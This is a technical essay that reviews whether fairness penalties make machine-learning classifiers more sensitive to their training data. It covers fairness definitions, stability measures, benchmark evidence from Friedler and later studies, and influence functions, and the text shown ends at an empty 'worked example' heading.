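# Fairness Penalties and Stability: Do Fairer Models Depend More on Their Training Data?

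## What are fairness penalties, and what does it mean for a model to be stable?

Fairness-aware machine learning aims to make predictive models treat demographic groups alike. One common method is to add a fairness penalty to the training objective, a term that grows as the model treats groups more differently. Training then gives up some fit to the data to reduce the difference between groups. Stability is an older concept from statistical learning theory. A learning algorithm is stable if a small change in its training data produces only a small change in the model it returns. Since 2018, researchers have asked whether fairer models are less stable, meaning that they depend more on which examples happened to be in their training data.

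A bank wants to use its records of N past borrowers to decide on loan applications. Each record holds a set of features (income, payment history, loan size), a group attribute such as race or sex, and a label that is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A learning algorithm uses these records to produce a model that scores each new applicant, and the bank approves applicants whose score reaches a threshold. This is binary classification, and a positive prediction here means an approval. Deleting the group attribute does little to make the approvals fair, because other features carry much the same information, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A postcode, for instance, often correlates with race.

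### Three definitions of fairness between groups

Suppose 100 people apply from group A and 100 from group B. In group A 60 of them would repay, in group B 40.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(approve | A) = P(approve | B). If the bank approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, the gap is 20 percentage points and the statistical rate (the smaller approval rate divided by the larger) is 0.67. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer et al., 2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The bank in this example would not meet the four-fifths rule either, because 0.67 is below 0.8.

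Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, meaning that among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share in each group. If it approves 54 of the 60 in group A (90 per cent) and 28 of the 40 in group B (70 per cent), the rates differ by 20 percentage points. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that among people who would default, the bank approves the same share in each group. If it approves 6 of the 40 in group A (15 per cent) and 12 of the 60 in group B (20 per cent), the false positive rates are unequal too.

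Five ways of lending to the same 200 people show how the definitions come apart. Each cell gives group A, then group B.

| Lending policy | Good borrowers approved | Defaulters approved | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Definitions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54, 28 | 6, 12 | 60%, 40% | 90%, 70% | 15%, 20% | None |
| Careful choice in A, random choice in B | 50, 20 | 0, 30 | 50%, 50% | 83%, 50% | 0%, 50% | Demographic parity |
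| More approvals in B | 54, 36 | 6, 15 | 60%, 51% | 90%, 90% | 15%, 25% | Equal opportunity |
| Equal error rates | 54, 36 | 6, 9 | 60%, 45% | 90%, 90% | 15%, 15% | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| Perfect foresight | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 60%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |

Hardt and colleagues use two of these cases to criticize demographic parity. It rules out a perfect predictor of repayment whenever repayment rates differ between groups, and it allows a bank to choose borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other. They note that a bank can do this without ill will when it has little training data on one group.

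The choice of definition also affects how stable a fairness score can be. Group B's approval rate is based on 100 people, but its true positive rate is based on 40. With the original model, the standard error due to chance is about 5 percentage points for the approval rate and about 7 for the true positive rate. So even if one fairness score is found to be stable, another may not be.

### Penalties and constraints

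With a fairness penalty, the bank trains its model f by solving

minimise over f: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, zᵢ) + μ · Ω(f)

The loss L(f, zᵢ) measures how badly the model's score fits the label of record zᵢ, and the sum gives the average loss. Ω(f) is the unfairness of the model on the training data. The weight μ sets how much the loss may rise for a given cut in unfairness, and μ = 0 gives ordinary training. Many learning algorithms also include a ridge term, λ‖f‖², which penalises the squared size of the model's parameters. This term is unrelated to fairness but matters a good deal for stability.

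The alternative is a fairness constraint, which states the permitted unfairness δ outright:

minimise over f: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, zᵢ) subject to Ω(f) ≤ δ

In practice, Ω is usually a smooth substitute for the approval gap. Each applicant is either approved or not, so the gap itself jumps when a score crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, which leaves gradient-based training without a slope to follow. *Stable and Fair Classification* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2019) describes a substitute based on the average signed distance between applicants and the decision boundary. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps each group's average loss within δ of the mean over groups. A model can satisfy a substitute of this kind exactly and still have a gap in approval rates.

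A penalty cannot always replace a constraint. If the loss and the unfairness measure are both convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), then under mild conditions a penalty with the right μ gives the same solution as the constrained problem. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so there may be no such μ. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example where no μ works: minimise cos x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalised version, cos x + μ sin x, has its minimum at π/2 when μ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 when μ is above 1, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible.

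Even in the convex case, the μ that matches a given δ depends on the training sample. If the bank retrains on new records with the same μ, the level of unfairness will change somewhat. If it retrains with the same δ, unfairness on the training data stays within the limit, but the effective weight on fairness changes. Two stability experiments on "the same" fairness intervention may therefore hold different quantities fixed.

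Some fairness interventions act before or after training. Pre-processing methods change the training data, for example by reweighting records, and then train the model as usual. Post-processing methods adjust the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for example by setting a separate approval threshold for each group. Separate thresholds require the bank to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision.

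### Four measures of stability

Let S be the training set and S′ a copy with one of its N records replaced, and let f and f′ be the models that the algorithm returns for them. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

|L(f, z) − L(f′, z)| ≤ β

for every training set, every replacement and every example z. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the measure in a version that removes a record instead of replacing it; a bound of β for removal gives a bound of 2β for replacement. They call an algorithm stable when β falls in proportion to 1/N, so that twice as many records halve the largest possible effect of any one of them.

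Uniform stability measures the worst case, so the effect of one unusual record on one unusual applicant can make β large. It also works only for a graded loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that if the loss just counts wrong labels, β can only be 0 or 1, because either the algorithm returns the same function whatever the data, or replacing some record turns a right answer into a wrong one. The theory therefore uses scores and smooth losses, even though applicants care about the label.

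Prediction stability concerns the label. It is the probability

P(f and f′ give X different labels)

when the training set, the replacement record and the applicant X are all random. Huang and Vishnoi prove a lemma that connects the two measures. If a change of at most β in the loss always means a change of at most τβ in the score, for some constant τ, then a replacement can flip the label only of applicants whose score lies within τβ of the threshold. How many people that is depends on the applicants, and β alone cannot settle it. A closely related measure, leave-one-out unfairness, asks how predictions change when one person joins or leaves the training set; *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) credits it to Black and Fredrikson.

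One record in many thousands seldom changes anything visible, so experimenters usually change more. Retraining disagreement is the expected number of people in a test set T who get different labels from models trained on two random samples S and S′:

|T| · P(the two models give X different labels)

Huang and Vishnoi estimate it by training on many random samples and comparing every pair of models. Each sample contains 75 per cent of one common pool, so any two share about three-quarters of their records. Models trained on samples with no overlap would probably disagree more.

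Self-consistency asks the same question about one person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it as the probability that two models trained on different samples agree on that person's label. They train B models on resampled copies of the training data. If B₀ of the models reject the person and B₁ approve, the estimate is

1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Suppose the bank trains ten models and applies them to four people. All ten approve Ana, so her self-consistency is 1. Nine approve Ben, which gives 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. Seven approve Cleo, which gives 1 − 42/90 = 0.53. Five approve Dev, which gives 1 − 50/90 = 0.44, about as low as the measure can go. With many models, the minimum is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Subtracting each person's self-consistency from 1 and adding the results gives a retraining disagreement of 1.22, which means that a random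 pair of these models differs on 1.22 of the four people on average. The total doesn't show that none of this disagreement is about Ana and much of it is about Dev.

### What changes, and what is watched

A claim about stability is incomplete unless it specifies what changes and what is measured afterwards. The training data can change by one record, be replaced by a new random sample, or have some records corrupted by errors or an attacker. The data can also stay the same while the random seed changes. The seed is the number that determines the random parts of training, such as a neural network's starting values and the order in which it processes the records.

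| What changes | Loss | Individual labels | Measured fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | Uniform stability | Prediction stability; leave-one-out unfairness | Shift in the gap after one replacement |
| A random resample | Spread of test loss over samples | Retraining disagreement; self-consistency | Spread of the gap or statistical rate over samples |
| Corrupted records | Largest rise in loss for a given share of altered records | Number of labels an attacker can flip | Largest gap an attacker can produce |
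| Only the random seed | Spread of test loss over seeds | Disagreement between seeds | Spread of the gap over seeds |

Some results for one row imply weaker results for another. Suppose N = 10,000 and β = 0.0001, so replacing one record moves the loss on any applicant by at most 0.0001. An attacker who replaces 300 records could move it by up to 0.03, since every replacement can push in the same direction. A fresh random sample replaces all 10,000 records, and adding up their individual limits gives a bound of 1, which is too large to be useful. However, random replacements partly cancel, and McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result that Bousquet and Elisseeff also use, bounds the typical shift at the order of β√N, here about 0.01. A model that barely changes between random samples may still be easy to mislead, because random samples almost never contain the records an attacker would choose.

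It is even harder to infer one column from another. If many applicants are close to the threshold, their labels can change even when the loss stays steady. Fairness can also stay steady while individual decisions change. Suppose the bank retrains its model and again approves 40 people in group B, but 10 of them are new and 10 who were approved before are now rejected. Twenty decisions have changed, but the gap is the same. Cooper and colleagues found real cases of this kind, with similar error rates between groups but near-random predictions for many individuals. In a small group, a few changed decisions can have a large effect on measured fairness. Among 20 people, two extra approvals raise the approval rate by 10 percentage points. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports that fairness scores varied widely across classifiers fitted to different subsamples of 1,000 records, particularly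 on the HELOC credit data, but this doesn't show how many individual decisions changed.

An experiment that changes the training sample and the random seed together cannot separate their effects. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) gives a definition of seed stability modelled on the classical definitions. With the data fixed, the probability that two seeds give predictions at least ε apart must not exceed δ (here a probability, not a fairness limit). Stability to the seed and stability to the data can each exist without the other. A logistic regression with a ridge term has exactly one best solution, so the seed makes no difference once training has converged, but the solution still changes when the records change. Similarly, a bank could average a neural network over thousands of seeds until the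 seed no longer mattered, but the average would still depend on the data.

An analyst can also abuse the choice of seed. Williams and Schuler describe a trial statistician who finds no drug effect, reruns the analysis with a new seed, gets a significant result and submits it. A bank could likewise retrain its model with new seeds until the measured fairness gap dropped below the limit, without changing its data or its policy.

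Stability is easy to confuse with two related ideas. The first is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models give the same person different predictions. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) distinguish it from variance. Variance measures how one learning procedure responds to different data sets, whereas multiplicity measures how predictions differ among good models for the same data. The seed is one of the arbitrary choices that produce multiplicity. The data can also influence it, because cleaning decisions, such as how to fill in missing values, yield slightly different data sets. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) found that such a choice could move the share of people with conflicting predictions from 14 to 24 per cent. The second idea is also called stability but means something different. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness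 through Distributional Stability* (2026), a stable predictor is a finished model whose outputs change little as the distribution of the group attribute varies. The model is not retrained, so the paper's result has no bearing on sensitivity to training data.

### Why stability matters

One reason is generalisation, the question of whether a model that fits its training data will do as well on new people. Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument rests on a swap. Training loss is loss on records the model has seen, and true loss is loss on records it has not. Take a new record z′ and put it in place of one record in S. The new training set S′ contains z′, the old one does not, and otherwise they are identical. Since all records come from the same distribution,

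E[true loss − training loss] = E[L(f, z′) − L(f′, z′)] ≤ β

On average, then, the model can look better in training than it really is by no more than the effect of replacing one record. Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee for a single training run. For a loss between 0 and M, and with β now the bound for removing a record, the following holds with probability at least 1 − p:

true loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4Nβ + M) · √(ln(1/p) / 2N)

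With N = 10,000, β = 0.0001, M = 1 and p = 0.05, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 0.06. β has to shrink like 1/N because the bound contains the product Nβ. If β shrank only like 1/√N, more data would never bring the bound to zero.

The ridge term is one way to achieve this. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that it keeps β below a constant divided by λN, and Huang and Vishnoi extend the result to learners with a fairness constraint. But an unstable model does not necessarily generalise badly. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels people by a vote among the most similar training records, has only a trivial uniform stability for one common loss, yet other methods give useful bounds on its error. The theorem also covers only loss, not whether the approval gap carries over to new applicants. That depends on the number of training examples from each group as well as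 the total.

The other reason concerns the applicants. US credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, and in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) relay the argument that this is harder when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The argument is about multiplicity, but it applies equally when the other model was trained on a different sample of past borrowers. The harm also depends on whether the applicant can go elsewhere. Someone rejected arbitrarily by one lender can try another, unless all lenders use the same model. In their review of multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues make a similar distinction between hiring, where people usually apply to several firms, and law or medicine, where a single decision may be final.

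Meyer and colleagues also asked lay people about equally good models that disagree. Learning of the disagreement made respondents doubt that the outcomes were fair more than it made them doubt that a model should be used at all. Respondents wanted a human expert to decide the disputed cases. They strongly disliked the usual practice of picking one model and ignoring the rest, and their least favorite option was the lottery that some philosophers recommend.

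## What first suggested that fair classifiers are unstable, and does that evidence hold up?

The suspicion that fair classifiers are unstable goes back to a 2018 benchmark, *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran several fair learning algorithms on the same data sets and found that the fairness scores changed considerably when they split the data differently. They knew of no earlier mention of this, and they concluded that fairness interventions "might be more brittle than previously thought". The paper was published at a 2019 conference on algorithmic fairness, and several later studies start from this finding.

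The scores did vary, but it is much less clear that the fairness interventions caused the variation. Ordinary classifiers' fairness scores vary too, and each new split also changes the test set, which would change the scores even if the model stayed the same.

### The 2018 benchmark

The benchmark used five data sets of very different sizes. Each run used two-thirds of the records for training and the rest for testing.

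| Data set | Records | Test records per split | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | 39 | Whether a firefighter gets a promotion |
| German credit | 1,000 | 333 | Good or bad credit risk |
| ProPublica violent recidivism | 4,010 | 1,337 | Rearrest for a violent crime within two years |
| ProPublica recidivism | 6,167 | 2,056 | Any rearrest within two years |
| Adult | 30,162 | 10,054 | Income above $50,000 |

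Friedler and colleagues tested four main fair methods. The Kamishima method adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression. The Zafar method constrains the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary. The Calders–Verwer method trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group, then adjusts the probabilities step by step to narrow the gap in positive rates. The Feldman method edits the features so that each has the same distribution in every group, then trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The baselines were four classifiers with no fairness component: a support vector machine, a decision tree, Gaussian naive Bayes and logistic regression.

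They repeated the random split ten times and measured stability by the standard deviation of each metric over the ten runs. Their main fairness score was the disparate impact ratio. This is the statistical rate with the disadvantaged group's positive rate always in the numerator, so it exceeds 1 when the model favours that group.

The clearest example came from the Adult dataset. With sex as the group attribute, the Zafar method potentially offered the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, but the standard deviation of its disparate impact ratio was so large that the researchers hesitated to recommend it. Its scores varied much more with race and sex combined into one attribute than with either alone. The researchers advised others to report results over "a moderate number" of random splits instead of relying on a single one.

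That advice is sound whatever the cause of the variation. The claim that the interventions are brittle also needs evidence that the four ordinary classifiers varied less. The paper draws the standard deviations as rectangles on a chart, but its text doesn't give the widths for the ordinary classifiers. The text comments on the stability of one fair method, the Zafar constraint, but doesn't specifically discuss the Kamishima penalty.

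Ten splits also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Two methods' standard deviations would have to differ by a factor of about two for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a standard F-test. That figure assumes the splits are independent, but splits of one data set overlap.

### How much of the spread comes from the test set?

Any two training sets in this design share about two-thirds of their records, while the matching test sets share only about a third. A fairness score can therefore differ between splits because the model changed or because the people in the test set changed, and the standard deviation over splits mixes the two effects.

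An illustration shows how large the test-set effect can be. Take a test set of about the size of Adult's, with 3,300 women and 6,700 men, and a model that predicts a high income for 8.3 per cent of the women and 25 per cent of the men. These rates are invented for the example. The disparate impact ratio is r = 0.083/0.25 = 0.33, and its standard error is approximately

r · √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

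where p₁ and p₂ are the two positive rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. For the women the term under the root is 0.917/274 = 0.0033, and for the men it is 0.75/1,675 = 0.0004. The standard error comes to 0.33 × 0.062, or about 0.02. So one unchanging model would score anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.37 on 95 per cent of such test sets. (With repeated splits of a single data set, the overlap would shrink this spread by nearly a fifth.) The formula is an application of the delta method, and Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, point to earlier work that used the same method to build confidence intervals for the ratio.

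The sampling error also depends on how fair the model is. The table repeats the calculation for some other invented cases.

| Illustrative model and test set | Positive rates | Ratio | Standard error of the ratio | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair model, 3,300 women and 6,700 men | 8.3%, 25% | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.7 points |
| Fair model, same people | 19.5%, 19.5% | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.8 points |
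| Fair model with few positives, same people | 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.5 points |
| Fair model, Ricci-sized test set (19 and 20 people) | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 16 points |

Making the model fair doubles the standard error of the ratio in the second row, even though both models are fixed and so don't vary with the training data. The error doubles again in the third row because the model makes few positive predictions. The standard error of the gap, by contrast, hardly changes in the second row and falls in the third. A comparison that uses the ratio can therefore make a fair method look unstable purely because of how the ratio is calculated. This might account for part of the spread that Friedler and colleagues saw, but we can't tell how much without the baselines' figures.

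In *Robustness of Fairness*, Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty isolated the effect of the test set by keeping the trained models fixed. They trained twelve logistic regression models on each of two data sets, COMPAS (the ProPublica recidivism data) and German credit, with post-processing on some to satisfy equal opportunity or equalised odds. They then drew 800 bootstrap samples from the held-out records (1,150 for COMPAS and 400 for German credit), each drawn with replacement and the same size as the held-out set, and scored every model on each sample.

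On COMPAS, the standard deviation of the unconstrained models' accuracy was about 1.4 percentage points, while that of their equal opportunity score (1 minus the absolute gap in true positive rates between groups) was about 4.5 points. The fairness score varied more partly because each true positive rate is calculated from only the reoffenders in one group.

After fairness post-processing, the standard deviation of the equal opportunity score fell to between 2.5 and 3.3 points. Most of this drop probably comes from taking the absolute value of the gap, so the fairer models' steadier scores don't necessarily contradict the 2018 benchmark. When the true gap is near zero, chance makes the measured gap positive in some samples and negative in others, and the absolute value removes the sign, which narrows the spread. A model with no true gap and the original sampling error of 4.5 points would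 have an average absolute gap of 3.6 points with a standard deviation of 2.7. The post-processed models had average gaps of 3.4 to 4.8 points, so they behaved much as a fair model with unchanged noise would. The same sampling noise can make fair models look less stable than unfair ones if the analyst uses a ratio, or more stable if the analyst uses an absolute gap.

Sampling error is worse for small groups, even in a large data set. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring this error leads to false alarms and missed harms. Bootstrap intervals, the usual remedy, become unreliable when a group is extremely small. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) adds that metrics such as accuracy and precision fluctuate as a small group gains or loses a member. The combined race-and-sex attribute in the 2018 benchmark produced smaller groups, so sampling error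 alone should make the results there scatter more widely.

But noise in the test set explains only part of the instability. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into ten parts, trains a model on nine of them and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test set. Every record is tested exactly once, so the full set of test data is the same for every division. Barrainkua and colleagues tried 10,000 divisions of the German credit data, with age as the group attribute. Equal opportunity scores still varied, and by more than accuracy did, with some fair methods varying more than others. Part of this variation could come from averaging over folds of 100 people, in which a group may have very few members. The rest must come from the models. However, this comparison didn't include an unconstrained classifier.

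They propose reporting a probability distribution for each fairness score instead of a single number. They build the distribution from each group's counts of right and wrong predictions. In cross-validation, they discount those counts because the models share most of their training data. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 test results count as about 526 independent ones.

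Models can also vary widely without any fairness intervention. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition model that differ only in the random seed. For Black speakers, the group with the worst recognition, the spread across seeds was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval computed from a single run. To attribute variation to a fairness penalty, an experiment has to hold the test set fixed, as Huang and Vishnoi later did, and also train the same learner without the penalty.

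### The case of the untuned baselines

In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) examined the code behind the 2018 benchmark and proposed a different explanation based on hyperparameters. These are the settings an analyst chooses before training, such as the strength of the ridge term or the maximum depth of a decision tree. Friedler and colleagues had tuned these settings for the fair methods but left the ordinary classifiers on the software's defaults. That matters for the fair results too, because the Feldman method trains one of those classifiers on its edited data. A decision tree on default settings usually keeps splitting until it fits nearly every training record, so a new sample of records can produce a very different tree.

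The code had other problems. It chose the settings that scored best on the test set, whose labels would not be available in real use. It also didn't rescale numerical features or fix the random seed for the splits. Without the seeds, Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the original results directly, although default settings gave them a similar level of variability.

They then used the German credit data to test the effect of tuning. They trained logistic regression and decision trees with default settings and with settings chosen by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They combined these classifiers with two pre-processing methods (the Feldman repair, at two strengths, and reweighing) and two post-processing methods, for a total of 1,344 runs across 16 random seeds. In many cases the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness scores varied less, most consistently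 with the Feldman repair.

This supports the view that much of the instability came from the underlying classifier rather than the fairness step. It also fits the theory, since tuning often changes the ridge term. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. In the abstract, the earlier variability is "often an artifact" of missing tuning, but in the results section it only "might be" one. The paper shows the comparison in scatter plots and does not quantify the reduction.

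The experiment also doesn't include a fairness penalty or constraint. It omits the Zafar method, whose spread the 2018 paper singled out, and the original benchmark had already searched over that method's settings. Tuning also can't remove sampling noise. Each test set held 200 people. If 60 were women and a model rated 70 per cent of each sex as good risks, the disparate impact ratio would still have a standard error of about 0.10.

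A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that poor data preparation can look like instability. On the 118 Ricci records, logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent often got fewer than half of its predictions right when the features were not rescaled. Decision trees, which don't depend on the scale of the features, gave the same results with or without rescaling. A few such failed runs among ten splits are enough to produce a very large standard deviation.

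### Attempts to repeat the result

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, came close to repeating the original design. They ran 13 fair approaches and several variants, including three versions of the Zafar method, ten times each on Adult, using two-thirds of the data for training. Most approaches showed low variance with very few outliers, and results on the other data sets were similar. The main exception was the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, whose precision varied a lot while most of its other scores were stable.

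The two teams used the same data set, the same proportions and the same number of runs, but reached opposite conclusions. Neither had said beforehand how much variation would count as unstable, so both may be describing similar numbers. They also scored fairness differently. Islam and colleagues used a version of disparate impact that ignores which group the model favours, so the folding effect would narrow the spread of their fairest methods. Their stability test covers the fair approaches but gives no separate figure for ordinary logistic regression, the same omission as in 2018.

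In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) compared debiased models with ordinary ones. They ran nine experiments on nine data sets with random forests, each over 100 train–test splits. For each split, they divided the fairness of every debiased model by that of the original model, so a ratio above 1 meant that debiasing had improved fairness. The ratios varied widely in nearly all the experiments, and many debiased models were less fair on new data than the originals. The researchers repeated the work with other software to rule out bugs. They argue that imposing a fairness constraint necessarily increases variance.

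The scatter is real, but it cannot establish the cause. Dividing one noisy score by another can add their noise together, and the result doesn't show which model was unstable. The test sets were also small. The one for the German credit data, a tenth of the dataset, had 100 people. The researchers kept every hyperparameter at its default, which Schelter and colleagues had warned against. Their follow-up experiments confirmed that the variance depends strongly on the base rates in the protected group, as their theory predicts, but the formula above shows that ordinary sampling error would produce the same dependence.

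Larger benchmarks have since adopted the advice to use many splits, but they haven't settled whether fair classifiers are unstable. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, applies each bias-reduction method to 20 random 70/30 splits and averages the scores, which removes the randomness instead of measuring it. Simson, Fabris and colleagues trained 5,440 models for *Bias Begins with Data* (2025). They applied seven fair methods and a baseline, unconstrained logistic regression, to 136 combinations of data set and group attribute, with five seeds and splits for each. They subtracted the baseline's score from each method's score on the same split, which cancels some of the shared test-set noise. A large share of the differences were no bigger than 0.01, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably from one combination to the next. These results are a reason not to judge a method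 on two or three familiar data sets, but they concern variation between data sets more than variation between samples of the same one.

Direct comparisons of spread with and without an intervention are still scarce, and they disagree. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

| Source and data | What changes between runs | Fairness score | Unconstrained | With a fairness intervention |
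|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamp and colleagues, COMPAS | Test data only | Equal opportunity | 4.4 to 4.5 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| Invariance method, Adult | Training seed | Demographic parity gap | 1 | 1 |
| Vision benchmark, CelebA | Repeated runs | Equalised odds | 0.6 | 0.7 to 5.8 |

The figures for Adult come from *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), which tests a method that removes group information from a model's internal representation. The method cut the demographic parity gap from 24 points to 1 without widening the spread across seeds. It also cut the equal opportunity gap from 39 points to 6, with a spread of 3 points both with and without the method. These results were measured on a deliberately altered version of the data, with a cut-off of 0.5 for positive predictions.

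On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, by contrast, the fairness scores of two methods that train against disparity varied much more than those of an ordinary classifier. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares an ordinary image classifier with many alternatives. The ordinary classifier's equalised odds score had a standard deviation of 0.58 points. Resampling the training data, a pre-processing method, raised this only to 0.71. The standard deviation was 5.76 for GapReg, which penalises the gap between groups, about ten times the baseline's, and 3.27 for MCDP, which also trains against a measure of disparity. GapReg's accuracy also varied about three times as much as the baseline's.

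This is better evidence against fairness penalties than anything in the 2018 benchmark, because it includes the baseline's spread as well as the penalty's. But CelebA normally comes with a fixed division into training and test images, so the variation probably reflects random seeds more than changes in the training data. Mixup, a general technique that blends training images and has no fairness aim, also had a standard deviation of 2.24, so changing the training method can make the score less stable even without a fairness penalty. On the present evidence, some penalties make the measured fairness of some neural networks much less repeatable, while other interventions have little or no such effect. These figures don't measure how many individual predictions changed, which Cooper and colleagues studied in their bootstrap experiments.

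Some fairness interventions are random by design. The equalised odds post-processor flips certain predictions with a calculated probability, because a fixed rule can't always equalise both error rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that a widely available tool, which sets a separate threshold for each group, gave different outputs in otherwise identical runs, even though the underlying classifiers all had fixed seeds. The tool makes some decisions at random, and its own seed had been left unfixed, which is the default. An experimenter who overlooked that setting while retraining on new samples would mistake the tool's randomness for sensitivity to the training data.

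## How can a fairness penalty change the weight of a single training example?

In the benchmarks, some fairness penalties made neural networks' fairness scores much less repeatable, while other interventions had little effect. A penalty can change a single training record's influence in two opposing ways, which helps explain why both outcomes are possible. In ordinary training, a borrower's record affects the model only through its own loss. With a fairness penalty, the record also affects the model through its group's average score, which one record can move noticeably if the group is small. But the penalty also dampens changes to the model, much as a ridge term does.

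### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a training record's effect on a model is to delete the record and retrain. Doing this for all N records takes N extra training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. The technique comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used it to trace a model's predictions back to the training records most responsible for them.

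Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss. Each record pulls on the parameters with its gradient, ∇L(θ̂, z), which is the slope of its loss, and at the minimum all these pulls cancel out. Deleting a record upsets the balance, and the parameters move until the remaining pulls cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If the loss is a steep-sided bowl, they move only a little. If it is shallow, they move further. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, give a short derivation of the result:

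change in θ̂ when z is deleted ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(θ̂, z)

In the simplest case, the model is one number θ with loss ½(θ − zᵢ)², so the fitted value θ̂ is the average of the data. The curvature is 1, and the formula gives a change of (θ̂ − z)/N when example z is removed. The exact change is (θ̂ − z)/(N − 1), which is almost the same when N is 10,000.

When a model has several parameters, the curvature can differ by direction. A record has more influence when its gradient points in a direction of low curvature (*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, 2025).

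### Two opposed effects

Let the model's score be linear, θ·x, and let the penalty be the squared gap between the groups' average scores, μ(θ·d)². Here d is the difference between the groups' average features, x̄_A − x̄_B. Deleting a record x from group B changes d by δ = (x − x̄_B)/(n_B − 1), and the parameters then change by approximately

(H + 2μ·d dᵀ)⁻¹ · [ ∇L(θ̂, z)/N − 2μ·( (θ̂·d)·δ + (θ̂·δ)·d ) ]

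The penalty appears twice in this formula. Inside the square brackets, it raises sensitivity because the record's effect on the group average has a weight of about 1/n_B, while its loss still has a weight of 1/N. If group B has 500 of the bank's 10,000 borrowers, the first weight is 20 times the second. In the inverse, the penalty lowers sensitivity because 2μ·d dᵀ adds curvature, but only along d, the direction that separates the groups.

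The squared gap does not split into one term per record, so the textbook formula doesn't cover it. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) extends influence functions to objectives of this kind. Its estimates closely matched the results of retraining in survival analysis, network analysis and ranking, but the paper includes no tests of fairness penalties.

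In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) aim to delete people's records from a model trained with a fairness penalty, without retraining it. The penalty is the squared average difference in scores between people from different groups who have the same label, which they say "entangles" the records. Multiplying out the square gives a sum over combinations of four records, two from each group. Their main theorem gives the deleted record a weight of order 1/n_g² in this sum, where n_g is the size of its group, but this counts only the combinations in which the record appears twice. It appears once in far more combinations, and including those gives a weight of about 2/n_g. In a group of 100, one record is therefore in about 2 per cent of the combinations, not 0.01 per cent.

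Experiments by Oesterling and colleagues offer some evidence of the small-group effect. When the Adult data is grouped by race, the minority group has about a tenth of the records. After the researchers deleted almost all of that group and retrained, the fairness scores of models with the penalty varied widely over five repeats. The scores of models without it showed no similar change. The researchers attribute this to the penalty, which needs enough people in each group to estimate the difference accurately. However, this extreme test doesn't show how much a single deletion matters in a group of ordinary size.

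Fairness constraints can have the same effect. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (Wang, Rockafellar and Ban, 2026) gives a general formula in which a deleted record has a weight of 1/N in the objective, but its weight in each constraint is one over the number of records in that constraint. If a constraint covers only one group, that number is the group's size, n_g. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) gives a bound on how far fairness carries over to new people, which depends on group sizes in a similar way, through 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2).

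### A worked example

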